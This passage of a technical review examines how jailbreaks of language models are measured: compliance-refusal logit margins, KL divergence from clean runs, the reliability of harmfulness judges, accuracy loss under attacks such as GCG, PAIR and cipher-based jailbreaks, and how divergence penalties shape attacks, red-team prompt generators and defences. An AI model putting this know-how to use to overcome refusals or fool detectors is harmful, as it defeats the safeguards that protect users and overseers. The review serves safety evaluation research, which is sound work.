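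The Temporal Logit Observability method tracks how strongly a model favours compliance over refusal as it writes. It uses a list of 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step, it averages the raw scores of the ten highest-scoring tokens from each list and subtracts the refusal average from the compliance average. The resulting margin is positive when the model favours compliance words and negative when it favours refusal words.

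Over the first five tokens, the average margins of successful and failed attacks differed by more than one standard deviation. A randomly chosen success had a higher margin than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The step at which refusal words first took the lead was a slightly better predictor, at 78%. A simple check for refusal keywords scored 75%, so tracking the probabilities improved the prediction only a little.

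Those figures pool all 12 combinations of model and attack, and results varied a lot among them. On Llama-3.1-8B with GCG, the five-token margin ranked a success above a failure 96% of the time, though only five attacks succeeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 55% with GCG and 52% with the multi-turn attack, barely better than guessing. Within each combination, the successes and failures were on different requests, so part of any difference may come from how firmly the model refuses each request.

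The margin does not measure KL divergence from the clean run, so it can miss the failures that matter most to the hypothesis. In the earlier three-outcome example, the successful attack made compliance about four times as likely as refusal, with a divergence of 1.37 nats. An attack that kept this ratio but moved 70% of the probability to nonsense would have the same margin but a divergence of 4.64 nats. Park and colleagues did not score coherence, so their 435 failures may include both refusals and incoherent output.

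### Similar success rates, different displacements

Park and colleagues argue that attack success rates hide differences in how attacks work. To compare attacks across models, they convert the margin to a common scale:

relative position = (successes − all attacks) / (benign − all attacks)

Each term is an average margin. "All attacks" covers every attacked harmful request, whether or not the attack succeeded, and "benign" covers harmless requests in the same attack format. A value of 0 means successes look like the average attacked request, and 1 means they look like harmless ones. Park and colleagues calculate the value once for the margin just before the response begins and once for its average over the response. They treat the two values as coordinates on a plane, and the distance from the origin is the displacement.

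DeepInception succeeded on 55.0% of requests to Llama and GCG on 56.7% of requests to Mistral, yet these two attack-model combinations were 1.01 units apart on this plane. Nine pairs of combinations had success rates within five percentage points of each other, and the median distance within those pairs was 0.57.

Displacement is hard to interpret, however, because it shrinks automatically as attacks succeed more often. The average over all attacks includes the successes, so

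successes − all attacks = (1 − success rate) × (successes − failures)

At a success rate of 80%, the numerator of displacement is only a fifth of the true gap between successes and failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and treat displacement as a complement to the success rate. Similar margins for harmful and harmless requests also inflate displacement, because they make the denominator small.

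The averages that Park and colleagues publish are enough to undo both effects. The last column below shows the result for the margin averaged over the response, as the difference between successes and failures in raw score units.

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Displacement | Success margin minus failure margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GCG | 8.3% | 3.94 | 1.9 |
| | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 1.03 | 1.9 |
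| | DeepInception | 55.0% | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Mistral | GCG | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| | Multi-turn | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| | DeepInception | 80.0% | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | GCG | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| | Multi-turn | 40.0% | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| | DeepInception | 58.3% | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Gemma | GCG | 33.3% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| | Multi-turn | 18.3% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| | DeepInception | 38.3% | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Displacement on Llama varies more than fourfold between attacks, but the underlying gap between successes and failures is nearly constant. On Gemma, that gap is about 0.5 for all three attacks. Much of the variation in displacement therefore comes from the scaling. The remaining variation is mostly between models, although raw scores are not strictly comparable across models and three of the model-attack combinations had five successes or fewer.

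None of the gaps is negative, so in every combination successful attacks favoured compliance words, on average, at least as much as failed ones did. If most failures were refusals, successes probably moved farther from a clean refusal than failures did, which is the opposite of the hypothesis as applied to all failures.

Park and colleagues also used the margin to stop attacks in progress. Their rule replaces the response with a refusal if refusal words have not taken the lead within five tokens. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping any answers to plain harmless questions, but it had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any of the four models. When harmless requests came in an attack's format, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of the answers. A version that also checked the margin before the response began wrongly stopped 12.6%.

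The perfect score on plain questions is odd. For the rule to leave those answers alone, refusal words must have scored higher than words like "Sure" within five tokens in every one, even though there was no reason to refuse. The margin evidently depends on more than refusal. It may fall because a model that has just written "Sure" is unlikely to write it again.

### Signals in the middle layers

All these measurements use the model's final predictions, but some evidence suggests that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in earlier layers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) examined this difference with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities at each token of the prompt, then measured how consistently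 it rose or fell across the prompt.

The trend measures distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones much less well at the final layer than at earlier layers in Gemma-7b, but almost equally well in Qwen3-8B. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the best measure ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one 94% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, and 76% of the time in Gemma. At the final layer, the figure was 93% in Qwen and 57% in Gemma, which is close to chance. For a second measure, the correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, the figure fell from 80% to 72% in Llama and from 80% to 46% in Gemma, but by less than one point in Qwen.

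The study by Nikolenko and colleagues has less to do with jailbreaks than its title suggests, because they did not check whether any prompt drew a harmful answer. Their harmful prompts also came from standard sets of harmful requests rather than from attacks on a model. When the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, the best measure's scores fell to between 35% and 44%, below chance. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful.

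Park and colleagues offer better evidence on this point because they had labels for success and failure. At a layer halfway through each model, they found the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then measured how far the activations moved along it during each response. On Qwen, this measure ranked successes against failures correctly 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the word margin averaged over the response. On Mistral, the figures were 91% and 68%. On Llama, the word margin did better, at 94% against 87%.

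### Disagreements that the reference does not explain

The two backdoor studies got opposite results because they measured from different references. That doesn't explain why *Watch the Weights* and Candogan and colleagues differ, since both measured from benign prompts. *Watch the Weights* found that successful jailbreaks were much closer to benign prompts than refusals were. Candogan and colleagues found that the output moved away from the benign average as the attack approached success.

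The two studies may differ because they tested different types of attack. Training can teach a backdoored model to answer a triggered request as it would any other, whereas an optimised suffix pushes a model that would otherwise refuse towards an answer and leaves more tokens plausible as the first. The studies also built their references differently, one from pairs of individual prompts and the other from an average of raw scores. Candogan and colleagues do not report how far a plain refusal was from their average, a figure that would show whether the studies really conflict.

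Their finding that attacks raise entropy relative to ordinary questions is consistent with a result from Park and colleagues, who found almost no difference in entropy between successful GCG attacks on Qwen and all GCG attacks on it. A suffix could make the output less predictable whether or not the model goes on to answer.

The differences between models are harder to explain. The detector was nearly perfect on Llama 2 but much less reliable on Vicuna, and the word margin separated successes from failures well on Llama but poorly on Qwen. Candogan and colleagues observe that attacks are easier to detect in better-aligned models. The minimum divergence may explain why, since a model that rarely gives harmful answers has to change more to give one.

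That reasoning doesn't fit DeepInception, which succeeded about as often on Llama as on Qwen but produced a gap in margin roughly five times as large on Llama. Park and colleagues attribute Qwen's weak results to their fixed word lists, and the better results from Qwen's internal activations support this explanation. The KL divergence between attacked and clean runs would cover every token in the vocabulary, so it might separate successful attacks on Qwen from failed ones where the word lists do not.

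## When a compliant response is not a useful one

Every comparison of successful and failed attacks depends on how success is defined, and changing the definition can reverse the result. In an invented example of 100 attacks, the model still refuses in 30, and its output is 0.1 nats from the clean run. In another 40 it answers fluently, at 1.4 nats from the clean run, and half of those answers are correct. In the other 30 it writes nonsense, at 4.3 nats.

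| What counts as success | Success rate | Mean divergence of successes, nats | Mean divergence of failures, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 70% | 2.64 | 0.10 |
| A fluent harmful answer | 40% | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| A fluent harmful answer that is correct | 20% | 1.40 | 2.00 |

All three rows use the same outputs. Successes diverge more than failures if nonsense counts as a success, and less if it counts as a failure. Requiring correct answers narrows the gap, because fluent wrong answers then count as failures and, in this example, they diverge no more than correct ones.

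### Output perplexity and harmfulness scores

The most direct evidence on incoherent output comes from Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. While developing an automated attack, they plotted each prompt's perplexity against that of the response, both measured under the target model. They coloured each point by its harmfulness score from StrongREJECT, the benchmark used in the strength sweep.

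Responses with high perplexity almost always had low harmfulness scores. The prompt's perplexity predicted failure less reliably, except above about 100, and some very unusual prompts succeeded when the response was fluent. As the attack improved, incoherent responses became visibly rarer by the third training cycle and had largely disappeared by the sixth.

This supports one part of the hypothesis, that attacks usually fail when they make the output incoherent. It is weak evidence about divergence, because the perplexity here is computed without a clean run. A fluent harmful answer can have low perplexity and still differ greatly from the refusal the clean run would have produced.

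The link between perplexity and harmfulness is also partly built into StrongREJECT, whose formula scores incoherent text near zero. Limbach and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, after finding that other judges made serious mistakes. Aegis classified empty responses as successful attacks, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harmfulness scores to toxic gibberish.

The gibberish came from a model protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers. A study using Llama Guard could therefore count the defence's intended output as a successful jailbreak. Such a model also undermines the hypothesis's assumption that clean runs are coherent. If the clean run on a harmful request is already gibberish, an attacked run that is also gibberish may diverge very little from it.

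### Whether judges reward fluency itself

Giving gibberish a low score is reasonable, since an attacker can't use it. The bigger problem would be if judges also marked down useful answers for being clumsy or marked up empty ones for being fluent, because part of the link between coherence and success would then come from the judges' scoring.

Ordinary judging tasks provide some evidence of this. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), most of the models tested preferred whichever of two responses had lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker relationship when judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

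Perplexity does not fully explain judges' preference for their own writing either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similarly low perplexity. The judges still clearly favored their own outputs on a coding benchmark, but hardly at all on a health benchmark.

These studies did not have judges rate jailbreaks, so the size of the effect there is unknown. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates a judge's bias from real differences in quality by subtracting trusted reference judgments from the judge's scores. Jailbreak researchers could do the same with blind human ratings, then check whether the remainder rises with fluency. If it does, the judge is giving extra credit for fluent prose. If the human ratings also fall as output perplexity rises, the judge's bias does not fully explain the link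 between perplexity and scores.

Human raters may be swayed by good prose too, so it helps if they score different qualities separately. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Two of them labelled 2,000 responses without knowing which model or attack had produced each one. They marked whether each response was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request, and counted it as a success only if it was both. Those labels can catch fluent text that is off topic, but they don't show whether the information is correct.

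### How much judges overstate success

Limbach and colleagues also checked their judge, StrongREJECT, against human labels. One author, who did not know which attack or defence was involved, labelled responses that the judge had scored above 0.8. In the worst case, an existing attack on the Circuit Breakers model had a success rate of 36.7% by the judge's scores but 11.7% by the human labels, an overestimate of 213%.

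That percentage comes from only 65 labelled responses, all from one attack on one model. The two rates correspond to 22 and 7 successes out of 60 requests. Because the author labelled only responses the judge had passed, the check could lower the success rate but not raise it.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff score. On a separate set of 40 requests to the same model, the same attack succeeded 85% of the time with a cutoff of 0.5 and 25% of the time with a cutoff of 0.8.

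Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that counting every non-refusal as a success is misleading. They collected 1,361 responses and scored each by the median of five people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, while their own rubric overstated it by 0.012. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank jailbreak methods in the opposite order from the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.394, compared with 0.846 for the rubric.

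Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. In the labels from Boreiko and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 92% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit using 6,642 human labels, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that the same classifier's accuracy was as low as 45%, on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests. The judges they tested were on average only slightly better than chance.

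Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. Boreiko and colleagues labelled responses of all kinds, which would include many obvious refusals. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already passed, then balanced harmful and harmless examples when calculating accuracy. Their low accuracy figures therefore describe the disputed cases, which are the ones that inflate a success rate. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

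A judge's instructions can matter as much as the underlying model. Boreiko and colleagues tested Llama3-70B as a judge with two sets of instructions. It missed 42% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones with the first set. When the instructions listed the categories of harm to consider, it missed 6% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Even a low error rate in the judge can greatly inflate an attack's measured success when the attacker can try many times. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, an attack that does nothing will appear to succeed on 99.4% of requests after 512 attempts each. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

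These errors can bias a comparison of divergence in either direction. If a judge counts harmless responses that are close to the clean run as successful attacks, successful attacks will seem to diverge less than they really do. If it counts gibberish as successful, they will usually seem to diverge more.

### Capability loss under jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues began their study after trying to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the responses they got were empty or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks that overcome refusal also make models less capable, which is close to the trade-off the hypothesis assumes.

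"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested whether jailbreaks reduce answer quality when a model has no reason to refuse. It applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to 171 ordinary MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most often prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to reduce answer quality more.

The measurement may explain part of that trend. Souly and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a jailbreak that turned a safety-trained model's output into nonsense would count as overcoming refusal. It would probably also do badly on the quality tests. PAIR and PAP were exceptions to the trend, and were among the most effective jailbreaks even under the stricter rubric.

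Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, replaced the judge with questions that have known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 grade-school maths problems, and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them through instructions or fine-tuning. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

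Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of the maths problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Other methods, including fine-tuning the refusals away, barely reduced it, so the model could still solve the problems and the loss depended on the jailbreak.

The tax also appeared in a model with ordinary safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. The baseline used the same problems reworded around harmless but odd subjects such as unicorns. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the alarming versions, but some jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26% relative to the baseline.

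Across attacks, success rate and tax had no clear relationship, which counts against a simple trade-off between overcoming refusal and preserving output quality.

Text can also be coherent when the tax is high. In one published example, a jailbroken model explained its calculation in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the answer was 20. With PAIR, some errors may come from changes to the question. PAIR uses a model to rewrite the requests. Nikolić and colleagues told this model to leave the problem unchanged, but if it dropped a detail, the target model could have reasoned correctly and still been marked wrong.

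PAIR did very well in one study and very badly in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also judged success differently, since a confident wrong answer can still score well on StrongREJECT.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum reasoning. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one.

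| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used put the question into a cipher, which the model had to decode before answering. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and successful decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak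 and kept the best result.

The questions were harmless, so the results measure how well a model works under a jailbreak's format, not how often the jailbreak overcomes refusal. Losses were also larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had an average loss of 40% when it worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions.

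If stronger models can stay coherent under perturbations that confuse weaker ones, fewer failed attacks on them will produce nonsense. Most of the remaining failures would be refusals, which are close to the clean run. The predicted pattern could then weaken or reverse as models improve, even if it holds in the small models that researchers usually study.

### Natural prompts, fluent responses and correct answers

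An attack can look normal in three separate ways: the prompt can read like ordinary text, the response can be fluent, and the answer can be correct.

Boreiko and colleagues measured how natural a prompt is with a deliberately simple language model. It estimates the probability of each token from how often it follows the previous token in a trillion tokens of text. A prompt counts as natural if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every stretch of eight tokens, a limit loose enough to accept 99.9% of ordinary text.

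They then adapted five attacks to stay within this limit and ran them on ten models. The strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, whose prompts were already readable, stayed at 13%. A stricter limit, which accepted 95% of ordinary text, had more effect, and the strongest attack struggled to exceed 25% on Llama-2-7B.

Naturalness also depends on the reference text. The looser limit rejected one of 300 plain harmful requests in English, 68.7% of them in Finnish, and none in Chinese. The English requests looked natural, although safety-trained models normally refuse such requests.

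An unnatural prompt does not necessarily lead to a bad answer either. Zhu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a prompt's perplexity and the loss of accuracy. The number of tokens the jailbreak added predicted the loss much better, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

Low divergence from the clean run guarantees none of these three properties. If a model ignores a string of gibberish in its prompt, the divergence is zero, but the prompt is still unnatural. Low divergence does limit how often a normally fluent model can produce nonsense, but 0.15 nats can be enough to raise the probability of nonsense from 0.001 to 0.05. Correctness can depend on a single token, such as a number in the answer. Lowering the probability of the right number from 0.9 to 0.5 can take a divergence of only 0.51 nats, which averages about 0.001 nats per token over a 400-token answer.

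Questions with known answers would allow a cleaner test of the hypothesis. In Nikolić and colleagues' setup, the model trained to refuse provides the clean run, and the original model provides a second reference distribution. For each attack, researchers could record whether the model answered, whether the text was coherent, whether the answer was correct, and how far the output diverged from each reference. A clumsy response would count as a success if its answer was readable and correct, so a judge's preference for fluent prose could not affect the result.

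Maths problems cannot show whether the same holds for dangerous requests. Answers to those requests need expert raters to check them, and measuring how much a jailbreak has worsened the answers requires a version of the model that never refused. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to such versions.

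## How divergence penalties are designed, and where they fail

A divergence penalty is a term in an optimiser's objective that penalises output in proportion to its KL divergence from a reference distribution. Developers use such penalties in ordinary training, researchers have added them to attacks to see how much of the attack's effect survives, and defenders can use them to bring the output of an attacked run closer to that of a clean one. A penalty's effect depends on its weight, the reference distribution, the direction of KL and the positions in the response that it covers.

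### How the weight sets the chance of success

The general form of the objective is

minimise: task loss + λ × divergence from the reference

The task loss is low when the output does what the optimiser is after, and the weight λ sets how much divergence a given improvement is worth. The constrained form replaces the weight with a budget κ:

minimise: task loss, subject to divergence ≤ κ

An idealised optimiser that can choose any output distribution shows what the weight does. Suppose it earns 1 when a target event happens and 0 otherwise, and the event has probability p in the clean run. Whatever probability q it aims for, it will reach q with the minimum divergence, since any excess costs something and earns nothing. It therefore maximises

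q − λ [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln( q/(1 − q) ) = ln( p/(1 − p) ) + 1/λ

and solving for q gives

q = p e^(1/λ) / (p e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

The optimiser multiplies the clean odds of the event by e^(1/λ). At p = 0.01, the clean odds are 1 to 99. A weight of λ = 1 multiplies them by 2.7, so q is about 0.03. A weight of 0.2 multiplies them by 148, so q is 0.60, and a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000, so q is above 0.99.

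The change is sharp because the weight λ appears as a reciprocal inside an exponential. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies them by 148.

| Clean chance, p | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.69 | above 0.99 |
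| 0.0000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

No single weight suits all of these requests. A λ low enough to give the request with p = 0.0001 a 10% chance of success gives the request with p = 0.01 more than a 90% chance. With a fixed divergence budget, the chance of success depends less on p. A budget of one nat gives a chance of about 0.36 at p = 0.01 and 0.16 at p = 0.0001, whereas a weight of 0.2 gives 0.60 and 0.015.

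Another option is to choose the success rate and work back to the weight, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proposes for training on right-or-wrong rewards. By the formula above, reaching q = 0.9 requires a weight of 0.33 at p = 0.3, 0.15 at p = 0.01 and 0.09 at p = 0.0001. The drawback is having to estimate p for each request.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the reward. GRPO, a common training method, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, so rare successes count for more. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the success probability after each idealised round of GRPO and gets the same formula, except that the standard deviation multiplies λ. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.1. The first round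 then raises the chance of success from 0.01 to above 0.99, whereas without the division it would rise to 0.03.

Real training is much slower than this. When Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths, its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate barely changed on questions that the original model never got right, as the formula predicts for p = 0.

### What happens when the ideal is out of reach

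With an ideal optimiser, lowering the penalty's weight only makes success more likely, but with a real one it can also add excess divergence. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that has five possible outputs, three of them correct, and an optimiser that must choose among a few imperfect candidates. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original model's proportions among correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time, but gives the same output in about 90% of those cases.

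The first candidate diverges from the original by 0.44 nats and the second by 1.22. The second scores higher once the penalty weight drops below about 0.064, because its five-percentage-point advantage in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for the extra 0.78 nats. Dymetman argues that the same pressure drives real models towards repeating a few successful outputs.

This complicates the hypothesis. If an attack behaves like Dymetman's optimiser, optimising harder for success can produce successful outputs with more excess divergence than some near misses, without any loss of coherence.

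### Choosing the reference

If the clean run refuses, penalising divergence from it penalises not refusing. Candogan and colleagues ran the one search that instead penalised divergence from the average over benign prompts. It never succeeded, although that average might seem a better reference for an attack because it consists of answers.

A KL penalty can also destabilize training when the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one next step. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents penalized for departing from a policy learned from experts. The researchers kept that policy's average action fixed and narrowed the spread of actions around it. The KL term and the training gradients exploded, and performance became unstable or collapsed. The penalty can grow without limit in that setting because the actions are continuous.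 A language model's penalty for a fixed opening stays finite, but it can still be 9 nats or more when the reference model is very likely to refuse.

The reference can be updated during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed reference can fail in ordinary training. The penalty has to be weak, or the model can never move far enough from the reference to perform well. But a weak penalty also lets the model move in bad directions and corrects it only after a lot of damage. In one constructed case, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. A basic training method then makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises at every step, and takes exponentially long to recover.

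Their remedy is to periodically reset the reference to the latest version of the model. The penalty can then be strong in each round, even if the model changes a lot over many rounds.

The safety drawback of a reset is that nothing limits the model's total distance from where it began. If every round reached its ideal optimum, ten rounds with a weight of 1 would multiply the odds of the target event by e^10, the same as one round with a weight of 0.1. An event that started at p = 0.01 would end above 0.99, and the model would have moved about 4.6 nats in total, though no single round would move it more than 0.13 nats. Developers who compare each version only with the one before could miss such a change.

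### Which direction of KL

The formula for q assumes that the penalty is KL(new‖clean), where "new" is the distribution the optimiser produces. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies why training can narrow a model to a single strategy, derives the optimum for the opposite direction, KL(clean‖new):

new(y) = λ × clean(y) / (c − reward(y))

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. When the reward is 1 or 0, the two directions give quite different chances of success.

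| Weight, λ | p = 0.01, KL(new‖clean) | p = 0.01, KL(clean‖new) | p = 0.0001, KL(new‖clean) | p = 0.0001, KL(clean‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Under KL(clean‖new), once the weight λ is well below 1, q is close to 1 − λ however rare the event was in the clean run. This mostly removes the problem of finding one weight for every request. This direction of the divergence penalizes abandoning what the clean run usually does, but barely depends on what replaces it.

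A KL(clean‖attacked) penalty would do little to steer an optimiser away from nonsense. In the earlier three-outcome example, the successful attack diverged from the clean run by 1.37 nats and the attack that produced nonsense by 4.29. Measured as KL(clean‖attacked), the figures are 1.15 and 1.35. The penalties are similar because both attacks removed most of the refusals.

Language-model training usually penalises KL(new‖clean), which misses the opposite kind of change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this direction penalises a model only where the model places probability, so the model can settle on one good kind of answer and drop the rest. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during training while penalising only KL(new‖clean). Raising the penalty's weight reduced KL(new‖clean) drastically, but KL(clean‖new) fell much more slowly. Very strong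 penalties brought the two together, but they suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones.

### Which positions the penalty covers

A penalty can also apply to only some tokens. The earlier 20-token example, where the first token decides whether the model complies, shows how much the choice of tokens matters. In the table, each run's score is its chance of complying minus its penalised divergence, with a weight of 1.

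| | Chance of complying | Score, all tokens penalised | Score, only later tokens penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.9 | −1.24 | 0.52 |
| Run B | 0.3 | −9.35 | −9.20 |
| Attack with no effect | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The attack that does nothing scores best of the three under a uniform penalty for diverging from the clean refusal. Run A loses mainly because of its 1.76 nats of divergence at the first token, which has to change for the attack to succeed. If the penalty excludes that token, Run A wins, and Run B still scores badly because its 9.5 nats of divergence are in text that doesn't make compliance more likely. Excluding the first token therefore turns a penalty that mostly opposes success into one that mostly limits damage to the writing.

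A clean model that has begun to answer may still turn back to refusing, and penalizing divergence in later text preserves that tendency too. The penalty also doesn't rule out repetitive loops, which can add little divergence.

Defenders can use the same asymmetry in reverse by penalising changes to the opening most heavily, as Qi and colleagues did during fine-tuning.

### A penalty tested outside jailbreaking

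The clearest measurements of what a clean-run penalty preserves and what it loses come from Jones and colleagues' study of attacks that slow down speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a fast drafting method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which saves time when the two predict the same tokens. The attacks use text that makes their predictions differ, so the main model accepts fewer drafted tokens and runs more often.

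The attackers in this setting have no need to preserve quality, and without a penalty, their attacks cut the main model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems by nearly 40% on average. Jones and colleagues then added a penalty on KL(clean‖attacked), using the matched comparison described earlier, and tried three penalty weights on four drafting methods.

The strongest penalty restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy in all but one combination of attack and drafting method. It also removed 66% to 95% of the attack's effect on the number of accepted tokens. The researchers conclude that most of the slowdown came from changing what the main model writes, so the penalty traded slowdown for accuracy.

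This is what we would expect from the minimum divergence for any attack whose success consists of a change in the output. The exception also fits. In that combination, a separate small model read the attacker's text and drafted the tokens. The attack reduced the number of accepted tokens by 12% to 16% at every penalty weight. It apparently changed the drafts but not the main model's predictions, so a penalty on the main model's output could not remove the effect.

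In two combinations, the weakest penalty produced a larger slowdown than no penalty, so more divergence did not always mean a larger slowdown. The experiment covered one kind of penalty and one task. Jones and colleagues also chose which version of each attack to keep by slowdown alone, which may have excluded versions with a better balance between slowdown and divergence.

A slowdown in speculative decoding can come from many small disagreements throughout a response, but a jailbreak's change from refusal to compliance often happens in a few words. We therefore can't use the speculative decoding figures to estimate how much of a jailbreak's effect a penalty on the later text would remove.

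### Penalties on a red-team generator

Some safety testers train one model, the generator, to write test prompts for another. A divergence penalty in that training usually applies to the generator's distribution over prompts (its policy), not to the tested model's output. Such a penalty doesn't measure how much a prompt changes that output, which may stay almost the same after a very unusual prompt or change completely after an ordinary-looking one.

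Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that a penalty on the generator gets in the way. They test defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. Their argument starts from a standard identity:

KL(generator‖reference) = −entropy of the generator + cross-entropy with the reference

Minimising the first term keeps the generator's prompts varied, which helps it find rare failures. Minimising the second pulls it towards prompts that are likely under the reference model, a general-purpose model with no information about what breaks the defence. In alignment training, the penalty is meant to keep the model near a well-behaved reference, but a red-team generator has to move away from its starting point to find anything new.

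Under the weight formula, if one prompt in 10,000 from the original generator exposes a failure, even an ideal optimiser with a weight of 0.2 would raise that share only to about 1.5%.

Yin and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy alone, but had to switch it off above a certain level. When successes were rare, the bonus dominated training, the prompts degenerated into incoherent text and the tests failed. This is the same trade-off as in the hypothesis, but it occurs in the test prompts rather than the tested model's answers. Their comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, because they also gave rare successes more influence on the generator.

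### Matching a refusal as a defence

A defender can make the divergence between an attacked run and a clean one the thing that training minimises. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, do this with a method they call LIRA. For each harmful request that the original model refuses, they make a second version that gets past the refusal through a bypass the defenders installed themselves. Training then minimises

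KL( original model on the refused request ‖ trained model on the bypassed request )

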